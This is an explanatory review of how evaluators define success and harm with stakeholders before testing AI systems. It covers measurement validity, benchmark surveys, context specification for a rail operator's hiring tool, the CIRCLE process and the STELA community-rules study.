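# Defining success with stakeholders before testing an AI system

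## Concepts, constructs and measurements

Evaluating an AI system means gathering evidence about what it can do, how it behaves and what effects it has, usually to help someone decide whether to buy, release, restrict or redesign it. Before testing begins, someone has to decide what will count as success and what will count as harm. The system's stakeholders are the people who commission it, use it, oversee it or live with its effects. They tend to state their goals in words such as "useful", "fair" or "safe", and they often mean different things by the same word. Researchers increasingly study how evaluators can find out what stakeholders mean, choose among those meanings openly, and turn the choice into something that a person or a program can score. Much of this work has been published since 2024.

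This research takes its vocabulary from the social sciences, which have long measured constructs such as intelligence, democracy and social class. A construct is a named property, behaviour or outcome that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from things they can observe, called indicators. Measuring even a physical property involves some choice. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that measuring height requires deciding whether shoes and hair count, and that sitting height may matter more for someone who uses a wheelchair. Measuring socioeconomic status involves many more choices. Income is a tempting proxy because it is easy to obtain, but it understates the status of an artist with a large inheritance and small earnings.

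Jacobs and Wallach (2021) wrote about computational systems in general, and argued that many of the unfair outcomes in that field come from a mismatch between a construct and the way a system measures it. The four-level scheme that AI evaluators have since taken up comes from earlier work in political science. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, wanted a standard that qualitative and quantitative researchers could share, and wanted to separate disputes about concepts from problems of measurement. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted the scheme to generative AI.

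### The four levels

The background concept, at the top level, is the loose set of meanings people attach to a word before anyone defines it. The systematised concept, one level down, is the explicit definition the evaluators choose, with its parts and boundaries stated. The measurement instrument is whatever produces the scores, such as guidelines for human markers, a trained classifier, a scoring rule, or a language model that grades another system's outputs. The measurements are the scores themselves.

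Four processes connect these levels. Systematisation narrows the background concept to a systematised one. Operationalisation builds an instrument from that definition, and application uses the instrument to score a set of cases. Interrogation checks the instrument and its scores, and can send the evaluators back to any earlier point. Evaluators also go back for practical reasons, since an instrument that turns out to be too expensive may force a change in the definition.

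The running example in the 2025 paper is text that demeans social groups. A dictionary-style definition, such as text that threatens people's sense of security or dignity, leaves much open. Wallach and colleagues therefore break the definition down into patterns that a reader could identify in the text, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The number of times each pattern occurs in an output is an indicator, and the sum of these indicators is the amount of demeaning text. They consider the concept fully systematised only after these steps, which require much more than giving a definition.

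The two sources use "indicator" differently, which can confuse anyone who reads both. Adcock and Collier use it for both the observable variable and the procedure that scores it. Wallach and colleagues include the indicators in the definition and call the procedure an "instrument".

### A library's "useful answers"

Suppose a town library has put an enquiry assistant on its website and wants to know whether it gives "useful answers".

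At the start, "useful" is a background concept. The reference librarian wants an answer that leads to a good source. A student wants the answer itself, quickly. A man filling in a housing form wants to know which desk to go to and when it opens, and the head of the library wants fewer telephone calls. None of them is wrong, but a single score cannot measure what all four want.

After talking to them, the library decides that an answer is useful if the enquirer could act on it without asking the staff again. It limits the definition to questions about its own collections and services, and it leaves out speed and tone, which it may measure separately. It then names three indicators, each a yes or a no:

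- the answer names a specific item, service or member of staff that the library really has;
- the answer gives the next step, such as a shelf mark or an opening time;
- the answer admits that the library cannot help, where that is true, and names a place that can.

An answer counts as useful if it meets the first two conditions, or the last one alone. This definition is the systematised concept. It is still in ordinary language, so the man with the housing form could read it and object.

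In the operationalisation step, the library produces a two-page marking guide with examples and counter-examples. It assigns two librarians to mark every answer separately and a colleague to settle their disagreements. It could instead have turned the guide into instructions for a language model. In the application step, the library draws 200 enquiries at random from October's log, and the markers judge 132 of the answers (66 per cent) useful.

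That figure covers only people who typed a question in October, so it leaves out anyone who looked at the chat window and gave up, and anyone whose needs arise only at exam time. Wallach and colleagues treat the choice of population and sample as separate from the four levels but equally important, because it determines how far the scores generalise. A real library would also need a context brief recording who uses the assistant and at what point in their visit.

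### Disagreements about meaning and about instruments

Someone who distrusts the 66 per cent may object to the definition or to the marking. A parent might dispute the definition, arguing that an answer her ten-year-old cannot follow is not useful, whatever it contains. A librarian might notice that the markers gave credit for shelf marks the library abolished last spring, in which case the marking needs correcting but the definition can stay.

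Wallach and colleagues call these conceptual and operational debates, and their main practical argument for the four levels is that they keep the two separate. The parent can take part in a conceptual debate without technical training, but she needs a written definition to argue about. If the library had gone straight from the word "useful" to a prompt for a grading model, its choice of meaning would exist only in that prompt and the code that adds up the results, where few people other than engineers would find it. Such a choice can greatly affect a test's results. For hate speech, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), a shorter first version of the argument, contrasts a practical reading, speech that promotes violence, with a normative one, speech that denies the basic standing of vulnerable groups. A test built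 on the practical reading would miss a good deal of text that is hate speech under the normative one.

The best-known debate about meaning conducted in technical terms is over COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. An investigation by Julia Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Other researchers then proved that a system like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the underlying rates of reoffending differ. Jacobs and Wallach read the exchange as a dispute about what fairness is. Equal error rates and equal meaning of scores reflect different values, and choosing between them is a political decision. Because the parties argued in mathematical terms, the people with the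 most to lose from that decision could hardly tell that anyone was making it.

The 2025 paper argues for a position and does not test how far the separation widens participation in practice. It also states that an evaluator can use the four levels without consulting anybody. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) notes that evaluators have drawn on psychologists and linguists for their definitions, but that there is still little work on how to involve community members.

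### Kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is never all-or-nothing. Social scientists distinguish several kinds of validity, each based on a different source of evidence. Five matter most when stakeholders and evaluators work on a definition together.

*Face validity* is how reasonable the definition, instrument and scores look to the people who examine them. If the desk staff read ten answers marked "useful" and find four plainly useless, something is wrong, though they may not yet know what.

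*Content validity* is the extent to which the definition reflects the most important parts of the background concept and the instrument reflects the definition. It includes the next two kinds of validity, as well as whether people contest the concept.

*Substantive validity* is the extent to which the indicators cover everything observable that belongs to the concept, and nothing else. The parent's complaint concerns substantive validity, since no indicator covers whether the enquirer can understand the answer.

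*Structural validity* is how well the rule for combining indicators matches the way they relate to the concept. If the library had just added up the ticks, an honest answer like "we cannot help, but the council office can" would have scored one out of three, lower than a worse answer that met more of the indicators.

*Consequential validity* concerns the effects of measurement on people and institutions, intended or not. If the library ties its supplier's fee to the score, the supplier has a reason to include an opening time in every reply.

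The remaining kinds of validity depend on comparing the scores with other data. Convergent validity means that the scores agree with trusted measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity means that they don't agree too closely with measures of something else. Predictive validity is about whether the scores predict related outcomes, and hypothesis validity is about whether they fit what researchers already know about the construct.

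A clear definition can still lead to a bad measurement, as in a case from American health care that Jacobs and Wallach retell from a study by Obermeyer and colleagues. Hospitals wanted to offer extra support to the patients who would benefit most, and took these to be the patients with the greatest care needs. However, they used models that predicted care costs instead of care needs. Costs depend on access to care as well as on health, so patients who were just as ill but had less access appeared to need less care. In the model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18 per cent of the patients selected for the programme were Black, and Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. Cost failed on substantive validity as an indicator of need, and the patients whom the model passed over bore the consequences.

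A stricter view of validity comes from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test can measure a construct only if the construct exists. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the safety benchmark HarmBench, adopts this condition. Researchers can investigate whether a model has a tendency to decline harmful requests. It is less clear what it would mean for the construct "useful answers" to exist, because the library sets that standard and could change it next year. On Borsboom's view, the 66 per cent may be better described as a rate of compliance with an agreed standard than as a measurement. The library can act on the figure either way, but the distinction matters more when somebody claims that one model is, in general, safer than another.

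### How often evaluators skip the definition

Wallach and colleagues write that machine-learning researchers often "appear to jump from background concepts to measurement instruments". Schwartz's newsletter post on validity, *Measuring What Matters*, also finds systematisation rare in AI evaluation. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) call it the step that current evaluations "most often skip". The largest available count seems at first to contradict them.

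That count comes from Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters* (the shared title is a coincidence). They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Of the 445 papers, 348 (78.2 per cent) defined the phenomenon their benchmark was meant to measure, and 47.8 per cent of those definitions concerned phenomena whose meaning is contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the 445 papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure.

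Most benchmark papers define the phenomenon they test, but the figure of 78.2 per cent is uncertain. Bean and colleagues had two reviewers independently code a random subset of 46 papers, and the pairs agreed on whether a paper defined its phenomenon only 53.7 per cent of the time. For a yes-or-no question, the review corrects for chance by doubling the rate of agreement and subtracting one. This gives a score of 0.07, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. The average over all 30 questions was 0.52. Such low agreement among specialists on whether a definition was present suggests that the definitions were unclear.

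A single sentence in a paper was also enough for the reviewers to answer yes to their question. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, both define a stereotype in general terms. According to Wallach and colleagues, neither connects its definition to anything observable, and the crowdworkers who helped to build them had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a factually true generalisation about a group counts. So it may well be that most papers define their terms but few systematise them. Bean and colleagues did not count how many systematise them, and their sample of conference papers up to 2024 also leaves out the tests that companies, hospitals or libraries run on their own systems.

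*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. Only 14 of those 36 give a principled reason for where they draw the lines. The others rely on their authors' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

Agarwal and colleagues describe systematisation as slow and mentally demanding, because people may grasp a concept intuitively without being able to spell it out, and any definition risks being too vague to settle cases or so exact that it excludes the wrong ones. This difficulty partly explains why people instead define the concept as whatever is easy to measure, or let crowdworkers label examples by instinct.

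Results are hard to compare when the concepts being measured are underspecified. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. Benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often ranked the models differently from other benchmarks with the same label, and some of the correlations were negative. The accuracy score of BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Desai and colleagues do not treat the weak correlations as proof of bad tests, since a concept such as bias may have several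 parts that do not vary together. Because so many of the concepts were underspecified, they often could not tell whether a benchmark was faulty or its developers had meant something else by the label.

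## Context specification for a single deployment

The developers of a benchmark must choose one meaning of "bias" or "refusal" for everyone who will use their test. An organisation deciding whether to use a tool in one workplace has an easier job, because it can ask the people there what they need to know. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) describe a procedure for doing this before anyone chooses a metric, which they call context specification. They treat it as a kind of systematisation that starts from what matters to the people who adopt, use, govern and oversee a system.

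Holmes and colleagues justify the extra work by pointing to the mistakes they expect organisations to make without it. Suppose a company buys a tool to screen job applicants, and its new recruits perform badly. The tool's rankings may be poor, or they may be good enough but overworked staff may have stopped reading the applications themselves. An evaluator who looks only at the model will blame the rankings in both cases. Holmes and colleagues also expect evaluators to fall back on weak proxies, and managers to rely on scores with no stable relation to what later happens to people.

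### From inputs to outcomes

The procedure runs from inputs through activities and outputs to outcomes. Holmes and colleagues take this layout from theory of change, a way of planning social programmes in which planners write down how each step should lead to the next, to make their assumptions explicit.

The team gathers facts about the setting as inputs. It lists who will take part, what the system is for, and what other uses are foreseeable. It also collects the organisation's constraints and norms, its documents and logs, and the regulations that apply. The participants should include people who decide on the deployment, people who will use the findings or answer for them, and people who stand to gain or lose from how the criteria are set. This last group includes people who never use the system, such as rejected job applicants in the case of a hiring tool.

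The activities turn this material into something measurable. In elicitation, the team draws out the participants' priorities through interviews, workshops, surveys and the reading of documents. In systematisation, it groups and filters the findings and writes them up as candidate constructs. In preliminary operationalisation, it works out how the system's behaviour could lead to the outcomes people care about, and what an observer could see along the way.

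A language model can summarise policies, logs and job advertisements and suggest topics for discussion. Holmes and colleagues would even accept one as a light substitute for elicitation when the team has little access to people. But informal workarounds, incentives and time pressure seldom appear in documents and typically come out only when somebody talks to the staff, so they regard the two methods as complementary rather than interchangeable. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), an interview, Schwartz calls the human part of the work "old school". People have to talk across departments, map workflows and agree on acceptable trade-offs, and AI can support this work but cannot do it for an organisation.

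The main output is the context brief, which contains:

- the stakeholders' priority items, each mapped to a construct and to candidate indicators;
- the context of use, including the workflow, the points at which someone makes a decision, and the constraints and norms people work under;
- linking mechanisms, which are plausible routes from the system's behaviour to an outcome;
- evidence needs, with a note on whether the system's outputs would be enough or someone has to observe its use;
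- assumptions and uncertainties, with what the team knows kept apart from what it infers and what remains open.

The linking mechanisms need the most explanation. In hiring, a ranking model influences reviewers through its scores and through the order in which applications reach them. A reviewer with too many files may choose from the top of the list, especially if the organisation rewards speed. An applicant lower down may then lose out because of the ranking and the workload together, and a test of the model's accuracy would not reveal this. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a similar four-stage framework, which also puts mechanisms before measurements because the way a tool changes people's behaviour determines what evaluators have to track over time.

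The procedure lists three outcomes: a shared account of what success and harm mean in this setting, a set of constructs for designing the evaluation, and a record of what nobody can yet observe. The brief does not contain final metrics. Managers can use these outcomes when deciding on a pilot, a wider roll-out or a withdrawal. An organisation that keeps its briefs can also see how its criteria change from one deployment to the next.

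### A rail operator's hiring tool

Holmes and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an invented case. A publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees recruits across 20 regions for the safety-critical job of Rail Operations Controller. It receives many applications and has little time to review them. It is considering buying a tool that ranks the applicants, predicts how well each would do in the job, and lets human resources (HR) staff ask a chatbot about them.

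The team maps the existing hiring process and sketches where the tool would fit. It interviews HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders, and uses a language model to search for relevant policies and regulations. Selected HR staff try a mock-up to see how the scores and the chatbot's replies work under realistic conditions. The team's four priority questions are whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework (productivity), whether employees rely on it too much and lose critical skills (over-reliance), whether the tool shifts liability to front-line workers (accountability), and who consistently benefits and who takes on new risks (fairness and equity).

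Holmes and colleagues print a short sample of the finished brief. The brief names three stakeholders: the HR screeners, the hiring manager, and an operations representative who is responsible for how the recruits perform. It then describes the workflow, in which the tool ranks the candidates and HR may accept, override or escalate the ranking. Staff use the chatbot for borderline or surprising candidates and during hiring meetings. They work under time pressure, can see little of the system's logic, and have begun to trust the top-ranked candidates by default.

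The sample lists three linking mechanisms. Staff in a hurry may over-rely on the rankings, the chatbot's summary may fix their view of a candidate before they read the application, and the tool may select for the wrong skills, since a controller's work includes managing disruption. Under uncertainties and evidence needs, the sample lists how often staff override the ranking and in which direction, whether they read the summary or the application first, whether anyone records the overrides, and how far the shortlisted candidates' skills depart from industry norms.

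The operator could find out in an afternoon whether its software records overrides, which a benchmark score for the ranking model would not show. If it does not, the logs will not show how often staff depart from the ranking, and the operator would do well to fix that before a pilot begins.

Other parts of the example are less developed than the procedure requires. The example names four constructs but does not define over-reliance or fairness, and it gives no indicators for any of the four. By the standard of Wallach and colleagues, they are still background concepts. The worry about disruption skills, the one most specific to a railway, does not fit well under any of them. The applicants are also missing from the interviews and from the sample's list of stakeholders, although the preparatory work identifies them as an affected group and Holmes and colleagues say that the process articulates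 what matters to them.

The four questions are not particular to railways either. *Real-World AI Evaluation*, a white paper by Schwartz and Waters (2026), lists them almost word for word as examples of what decision-makers in any organisation might ask. It presents the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), the Virginia State University initiative under which Holmes and colleagues also worked. The rail case therefore shows how to sort concerns under constructs, but it cannot show that talking to a rail operator's staff would turn up concerns that an experienced evaluator would have missed.

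### Model outputs or observation in use

Holmes and colleagues divide evidence into two kinds. *In silico* evidence comes from tests run entirely on a computer, such as benchmarks and simulations. *In situ* evidence comes from watching people use the system where they work. The constructs and linking mechanisms in the brief determine which kind is needed. If a mechanism depends on what a person does, as over-reliance under time pressure does, computer tests alone will not be enough. They may be enough for a construct that concerns only the system's behavior, regardless of who uses it.

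Holmes and colleagues work through this reasoning for only one of the four constructs, over-reliance. Extending it to the other three gives roughly the following division.

| Construct | What the tool's outputs could show | What someone would have to observe in use |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | How quickly the tool ranks a batch, and how often its summaries misstate an application | How long screeners spend checking and correcting it |
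| Over-reliance | How often the ranking is wrong, and so how costly blind trust would be | Whether screeners override it, and how well they screen without it |
| Accountability | Very little | Who signs off a shortlist, and who takes the blame for a bad hire |
| Fairness and equity | Whether an applicant's rank changes when only the name does | Who reaches an interview once staff have acted on the ranking |

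Three of the four constructs need both kinds of evidence, which suggests running the computer tests first because they are cheaper and easier to repeat. If changing an applicant's name changes the ranking, the operator can send the tool back before asking any screener to take part in a trial. Passing this test does not establish fairness, because the staff may still treat equally ranked applicants differently.

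The question about lost skills needs a carefully chosen comparison. Mondal and Bhardwaj define a tool's utility to a person as U = C(after) − C(before), where C is a set of indicators of what the person can do, such as the quality of decisions or how much the person retains. The "before" term depends on what the evaluators want to know. They can test whether the tool helps at the moment of use by comparing assisted with unassisted work at the same point in time. But to find out whether screeners have lost a skill, they need to compare how well the screeners worked before the tool arrived with how well they work without it some months later. The operator can only measure that baseline before the roll-out.

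Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published a method that takes the opposite approach to evidence. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) also begins with the setting. Subject experts and people who know how the organisation uses the system specify who will use it, for what purpose, and what the test will not cover. The evaluators then break each broad requirement into acceptance criteria specific enough that each can be marked "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined" from a single response. For example, if a chatbot advises the public during a measles outbreak, one criterion under the requirement not to increase transmission is that it must ask about vaccination status instead of assuming it. Experts give more weight to criteria where failure would do more harm.

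Criteria that can be checked against a single response are easy to audit and reuse, and they suit anything the chatbot writes. But no single response can show whether callers follow the advice or whether the clinic's staff have stopped checking it. Schwartz makes the same point about over-reliance in the interview, saying that an evaluator has to know whether people accept an output without question, double-check it or ignore it. A team that allows only single-response criteria has to drop these concerns or replace them with a proxy. A context brief can list them as evidence needs, even if the organisation does not yet have the resources to meet them.

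### The first of six stages

Context specification is the first of six stages in *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026), a process for evaluating AI systems in real settings. The name is an acronym of the stages. Each stage produces a document that the next one uses, and Schwartz and colleagues follow one worry about a school chatbot through all six.

| Stage | Deliverable | In the classroom example |
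|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Context brief | School leaders, teachers and communities fear that teachers and students will defer their own judgement to the chatbot. Evaluators name this over-reliance. |
| Identify | Evaluation design plan | Evaluators narrow the construct to changes in how people review content and defer decisions, and write test scenarios. |
| Represent | Evaluation execution plan | Teachers from different schools, with varied seniority and experience of AI, take part in trials. |
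| Compare | Findings synthesis report | Evaluators look at how often teachers check AI-generated quizzes against the required learning outcomes, and compare this with automated runs. |
| Learn | Stakeholder insights brief | Participants and stakeholders discuss the local results and what to do about them. |
| Extend | Continuous monitoring plan | Schools and districts watch for over-reliance and for drifting learning outcomes. |

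The team uses the findings from monitoring in a new round of context specification, where it can revise a construct that no longer fits the deployment. If the first brief leaves out what students worry about, the team can collect careful evidence about the wrong thing in the later stages and may not discover the omission until monitoring begins.

In *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, Briggs, Westling and Skeadas (2026) take a version of the classroom brief into the second stage, with a quiz generator for pupils aged 14 to 16 and a tool that helps science teachers prepare and mark work. To measure over-reliance, they set out tasks of 10 to 15 minutes and yes-or-no criteria for scoring the logs. They define over-reliance as "offloading cognitive agency to the AI chatbot", whereas Schwartz and colleagues write of people deferring decisions and judgements. The same behaviour could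 count as over-reliance under one definition but not the other. For example, a teacher who has the tool draft a routine quiz and then checks every question has handed over some of the thinking but kept the judgement. Briggs and colleagues place such cases on a spectrum from reasonable reliance to over-reliance. In an earlier newsletter post, *Shifting the AI Evaluation Lens*, Schwartz suggests refining the construct through repeated field testing, which implies that a first brief's definition is provisional.

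### Evidence from practice

All these examples are hypothetical, including the rail operator, the school and the organisation in Mondal and Bhardwaj's illustration, which is deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. Holmes and colleagues state that their case cannot replace empirical observation, and they call for trials in real deployments, with real limits on time, staff and money.

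No account of a real deployment that went through context specification appears to have been published. The FRAME forum would be the obvious source, but its web page, Virginia State University's *FRAME*, described only its testing facilities, membership and governance in late November 2026 and reported no completed trial. The transport example in the white paper describes only what sponsors "might" do.

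Even a completed FRAME trial would test something slightly different, because the forum does not use organisations' internal data. Schwartz and Waters plan to recreate workplaces in a "testing sandbox", where remote panels, including specialists such as nurses or civil servants, work through stand-in scenarios. That protects confidential information, but a context brief is supposed to capture the habits of one HR department, and a panel of HR staff from elsewhere may not share them. Schwartz directs the forum and co-founded Civitaas, the company that manages it, and FRAME offers paid tiers to sponsors. According to the white paper, a firewall will separate sponsors from the scientific work, but a test by people with no stake in the method would still be stronger evidence.

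Evaluators of AI tools in Britain's National Health Service have experience of real deployments, though not of this procedure. *Lessons From the NHS AI Awards* recommends involving stakeholders early and auditing the local care pathway, along with neighbouring services that the tool affects only indirectly. This supports the premise that evaluators need to know the local workflow. The advice about neighbouring services would also improve the rail brief, which could cover what happens in the control rooms if the tool sends them the wrong recruits.

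The procedure depends on complete and up-to-date policies, process maps and incident logs, but Holmes and colleagues cite reviews which found that AI documentation is often incomplete and out of date. A language model that searches poor documents will still produce a tidy summary, and only someone who knows the workplace is likely to notice what is missing or outdated. The team also needs a combination of technical, measurement and facilitation skills. Experience with AI impact assessments suggests that many organisations lack the in-house expertise to run this kind of elicitation. Schwartz and colleagues concede that many teams may be unable to carry out all of CIRCLE on their own.

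Getting people to speak candidly may be harder than getting the necessary documents or skills. Holmes and colleagues note that politics, incentives and culture can limit what people will say, agree to and put on record, and they leave measuring the effect to future research. In the rail case, a screener would have to say that the tool shifts liability to front-line staff, possibly in front of the manager who chose it.

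For *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026), a project of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Carnegie Mellon University, Choong, Greene and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from the American financial sector. They wanted test scenarios for a whole sector rather than one deployment, but their worksheet includes much of the same information as a context brief: the use case, the sector, direct and indirect users, intended outcomes, expected good and bad effects, and performance measures. The experts received the worksheet in advance and discussed it in video meetings of about an hour, with two to four people from each organisation, which suggests that busy specialists can work through a structured form of this kind.

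All the uses the experts described were internal, such as helping software developers or drafting credit memos, although they stressed that their industry "can't get it wrong" with customers. Choong and colleagues suggest that the experts may have hesitated to discuss customer-facing uses, or that a cautious sector has fewer of them, but they could not tell which from the meetings. The researchers then used a language model, with human review at each step, to expand six of the use cases into 107 detailed scenarios, all of which start from uses the experts were willing to raise.

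## Choosing participants and eliciting their concerns

Any set of criteria, like the scenarios for the financial sector, depends on whom the evaluators ask and how. Health and policy researchers have worked on both problems for decades, but AI evaluators have so far adopted only some of their methods.

### Who takes part

Holmes and colleagues want to consult the people who make decisions, those who use the findings or are accountable for them, and those affected by the criteria. Leaving out any of these groups creates a fairly predictable gap.

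In the rail operator's case, the senior managers know the budget and the legal obligations, and only they can say what result would make them cancel the purchase. But they probably don't screen applications themselves. If the evaluators spoke only to them, they might settle on criteria such as cost per recruit without learning how staff check a ranking. The screeners know how the work is done, but they see only the applications that reach them, and they have an interest in avoiding blame for a bad hire. Rejected applicants know what it is like to be turned down without a reason, but many won't know that software ranked them. They are also the hardest group to find and the easiest to leave out.

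A language model can help draw up the list of stakeholder groups. For *From blur to blueprint* (2026), a study of how to evaluate technologies for dismantling used car batteries, researchers gave the same prompt to four AI tools, merged the answers and took them to a workshop. The participants filtered the list and added only a few groups. The tools may have found nearly every group that mattered, or the long list may have discouraged participants from looking for gaps. A second workshop that started without a list would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

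Evaluators can then find individuals through purposive sampling, where they look for people with particular characteristics, or snowball sampling, where they ask participants to suggest others. Snowball sampling tends to bring in people who know one another. In *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, Schifano and Niederberger (2025) reviewed 287 studies that used repeated surveys of experts to reach agreement. Of these, 78 per cent used purposive sampling and 29 per cent used snowball sampling, with some using both. Only about a quarter included patients or other affected people on the panel. Schifano and Niederberger also warn that when groups differ in size, the largest can skew the overall result towards its own view.

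When affected people are hard to recruit, professionals often stand in for them. *The patient experience in community mental health services for older people* aimed to produce a measure of patients' experience. The researchers needed more people for one exercise and recruited practitioners, mainly because time was short. They called this common but not ideal, and checked whether the two groups' answers were similar enough to combine.

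AI evaluators have chosen very different participants. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric for scoring health-related AI outputs, developed with a panel of 23 experts who were all investigators on the study. The panel consisted of physicians, pharmacists, psychologists, administrators and researchers. The paper mentions no patients on the panel, although "Empathetic" is one of the rubric's ten domains. For *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, 221 people from 45 countries rated the tasks and criteria, and learners were one of the six groups. The criteria averaged 4.18, against a target of 3.5. But participants were rating criteria that already existed, so their ratings don't necessarily show which criteria learners would have chosen themselves.

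### Documents and working knowledge

Evaluators need both explicit and tacit knowledge from a setting. Explicit knowledge is what an organisation has written down, such as policies, procedures and formal requirements. Tacit knowledge is what people have learned by doing the work, including practical judgement, shortcuts and an understanding of which rules matter.

Suppose the rail operator's procedure requires two people to read every application. A screener might explain that when 300 arrive on a Monday, the second reader just initials the form. An evaluator who had read only the procedure would count on a second check that doesn't happen when the office is busy, which is also when staff are most likely to rely on the tool's ranking.

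Private interviews and process mapping bring out different information. A private interview is the best chance of hearing about the initialled forms, since the screener might not mention them in front of a manager. But when people describe their work, they leave out whatever has become routine. Process mapping helps uncover these omissions. Staff draw each step of a task, showing who does it and what they pass on to whom, and the evaluator asks what happens when a step goes wrong. A difference between their drawing and the official flow chart often points to a workaround.

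Focus groups are better for finding out why people hold a view, because participants have to explain themselves to others who may disagree, and they sometimes change their minds. But a confident speaker or a senior colleague can silence the rest. Showing people concrete outputs works well for those who cannot state a criterion in the abstract. Someone who has no view on "appropriate tone" may know at once what is wrong with a particular reply. But people can only react to what evaluators show them, and a transcript does not show effects on workload.

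Besides summarising documents beforehand, a language model can look for considerations that stakeholders might overlook and extend the analysis to many similar settings, as Schwartz and colleagues suggest. Holmes and colleagues would also let it help refine people's priorities after the meetings. For the rail operator, it could find that the policy lets screeners override the ranking but that nobody has written down when they should, and suggest asking about this in interviews. It could not find out how often they override the ranking or what their manager says when they do. A list of topics prepared in advance steers the conversation, so it makes sense to ask people what matters to them before showing them the list.

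### STELA

Developers have often chosen the criteria for chatbots themselves. According to *Desired behaviors*, Anthropic's researchers chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" in 2021 because the words were simple, memorable and seemed to cover most of what they wanted. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) instead consulted people from historically marginalised groups in the United States to develop rules for a chatbot to follow. Developing a test involves the same problem of eliciting people's concerns.

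To prepare material for discussion, the researchers asked specialists in hateful speech, including journalists, academics and civil rights lawyers, for themes and examples of harmful language about each group. A language model then wrote hundreds of conversations per theme in which a user tries to get an inappropriate reply from a chatbot. The researchers chose 6 to 10 of these conversations for each session. They looked for borderline cases to find out where participants draw the line and to avoid exposing them to needlessly toxic text.

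In the second stage, 44 people took part in eight 90-minute online focus groups, two for each community. The participants were 12 women, 9 Latina/o/x participants, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Before the session, each person rated the appropriateness of the chatbot's replies on a seven-point scale and could give reasons. The group then discussed each conversation, and everyone rated it again without seeing the others' ratings. In each community's first session, the moderator also asked which themes were missing, and the researchers added these to the material for the second session.

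In the third stage, two of the researchers independently turned the comments into rules. When a participant said that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", the provisional rule was that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. The researchers kept every rule that either had found and merged those that overlapped, which left 38. In the last stage, outside specialists compared the rules with the participants' words.

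In one conversation that participants discussed, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks a chatbot about a scholarship for a doctorate. The chatbot first says the user is probably eligible, then says the user is not after learning that they have worked as a software engineer for five years. Participants thought it should have said it could not tell and referred the user to someone who could. They worried that a hasty "no" might put someone off higher education altogether. The 38 rules include admitting uncertainty, citing sources, and not assuming things about users that they haven't stated.

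Bergman and colleagues sorted these rules into ten categories, along with the rules developers wrote for Anthropic's Claude (57 rules), DeepMind's Sparrow (23) and Meta's Llama 2 (11). A rule could fall into more than one category, so each percentage is a share of all the category labels in a set. Eight of the ten categories appear below.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
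| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humble | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Factual | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Honest | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Rights-respecting | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Deferential | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

The participants put much more weight on impartiality and less on preventing harm than the developers did. Bergman and colleagues suggest that people whose experiences others often play down may be especially alert to a chatbot that does the same.

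Some of the difference probably comes from the method. The researchers had removed the most toxic conversations, so participants had little reason to ask for rules against such content. All the conversations concerned offensive speech about the participants' own communities, so it is unsurprising that nobody brought up privacy or AI systems seeking power. Similar norms may also have ended up in different rows, because a STELA rule against prejudice towards ethnic groups counts as "impartial" while the definition of "rights-respecting" includes freedom from discrimination. The table is stronger evidence that participants had concerns the developers had neglected than that participants cared less about harm or rights.

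The differences between the communities are based on small numbers. Consideration for users made up 19 per cent of the women's labels, or four out of 21. The specific rules may be more useful, because they include two that a developer could easily miss. Latina/o/x participants wanted the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants did not want it to infer race from skin colour.

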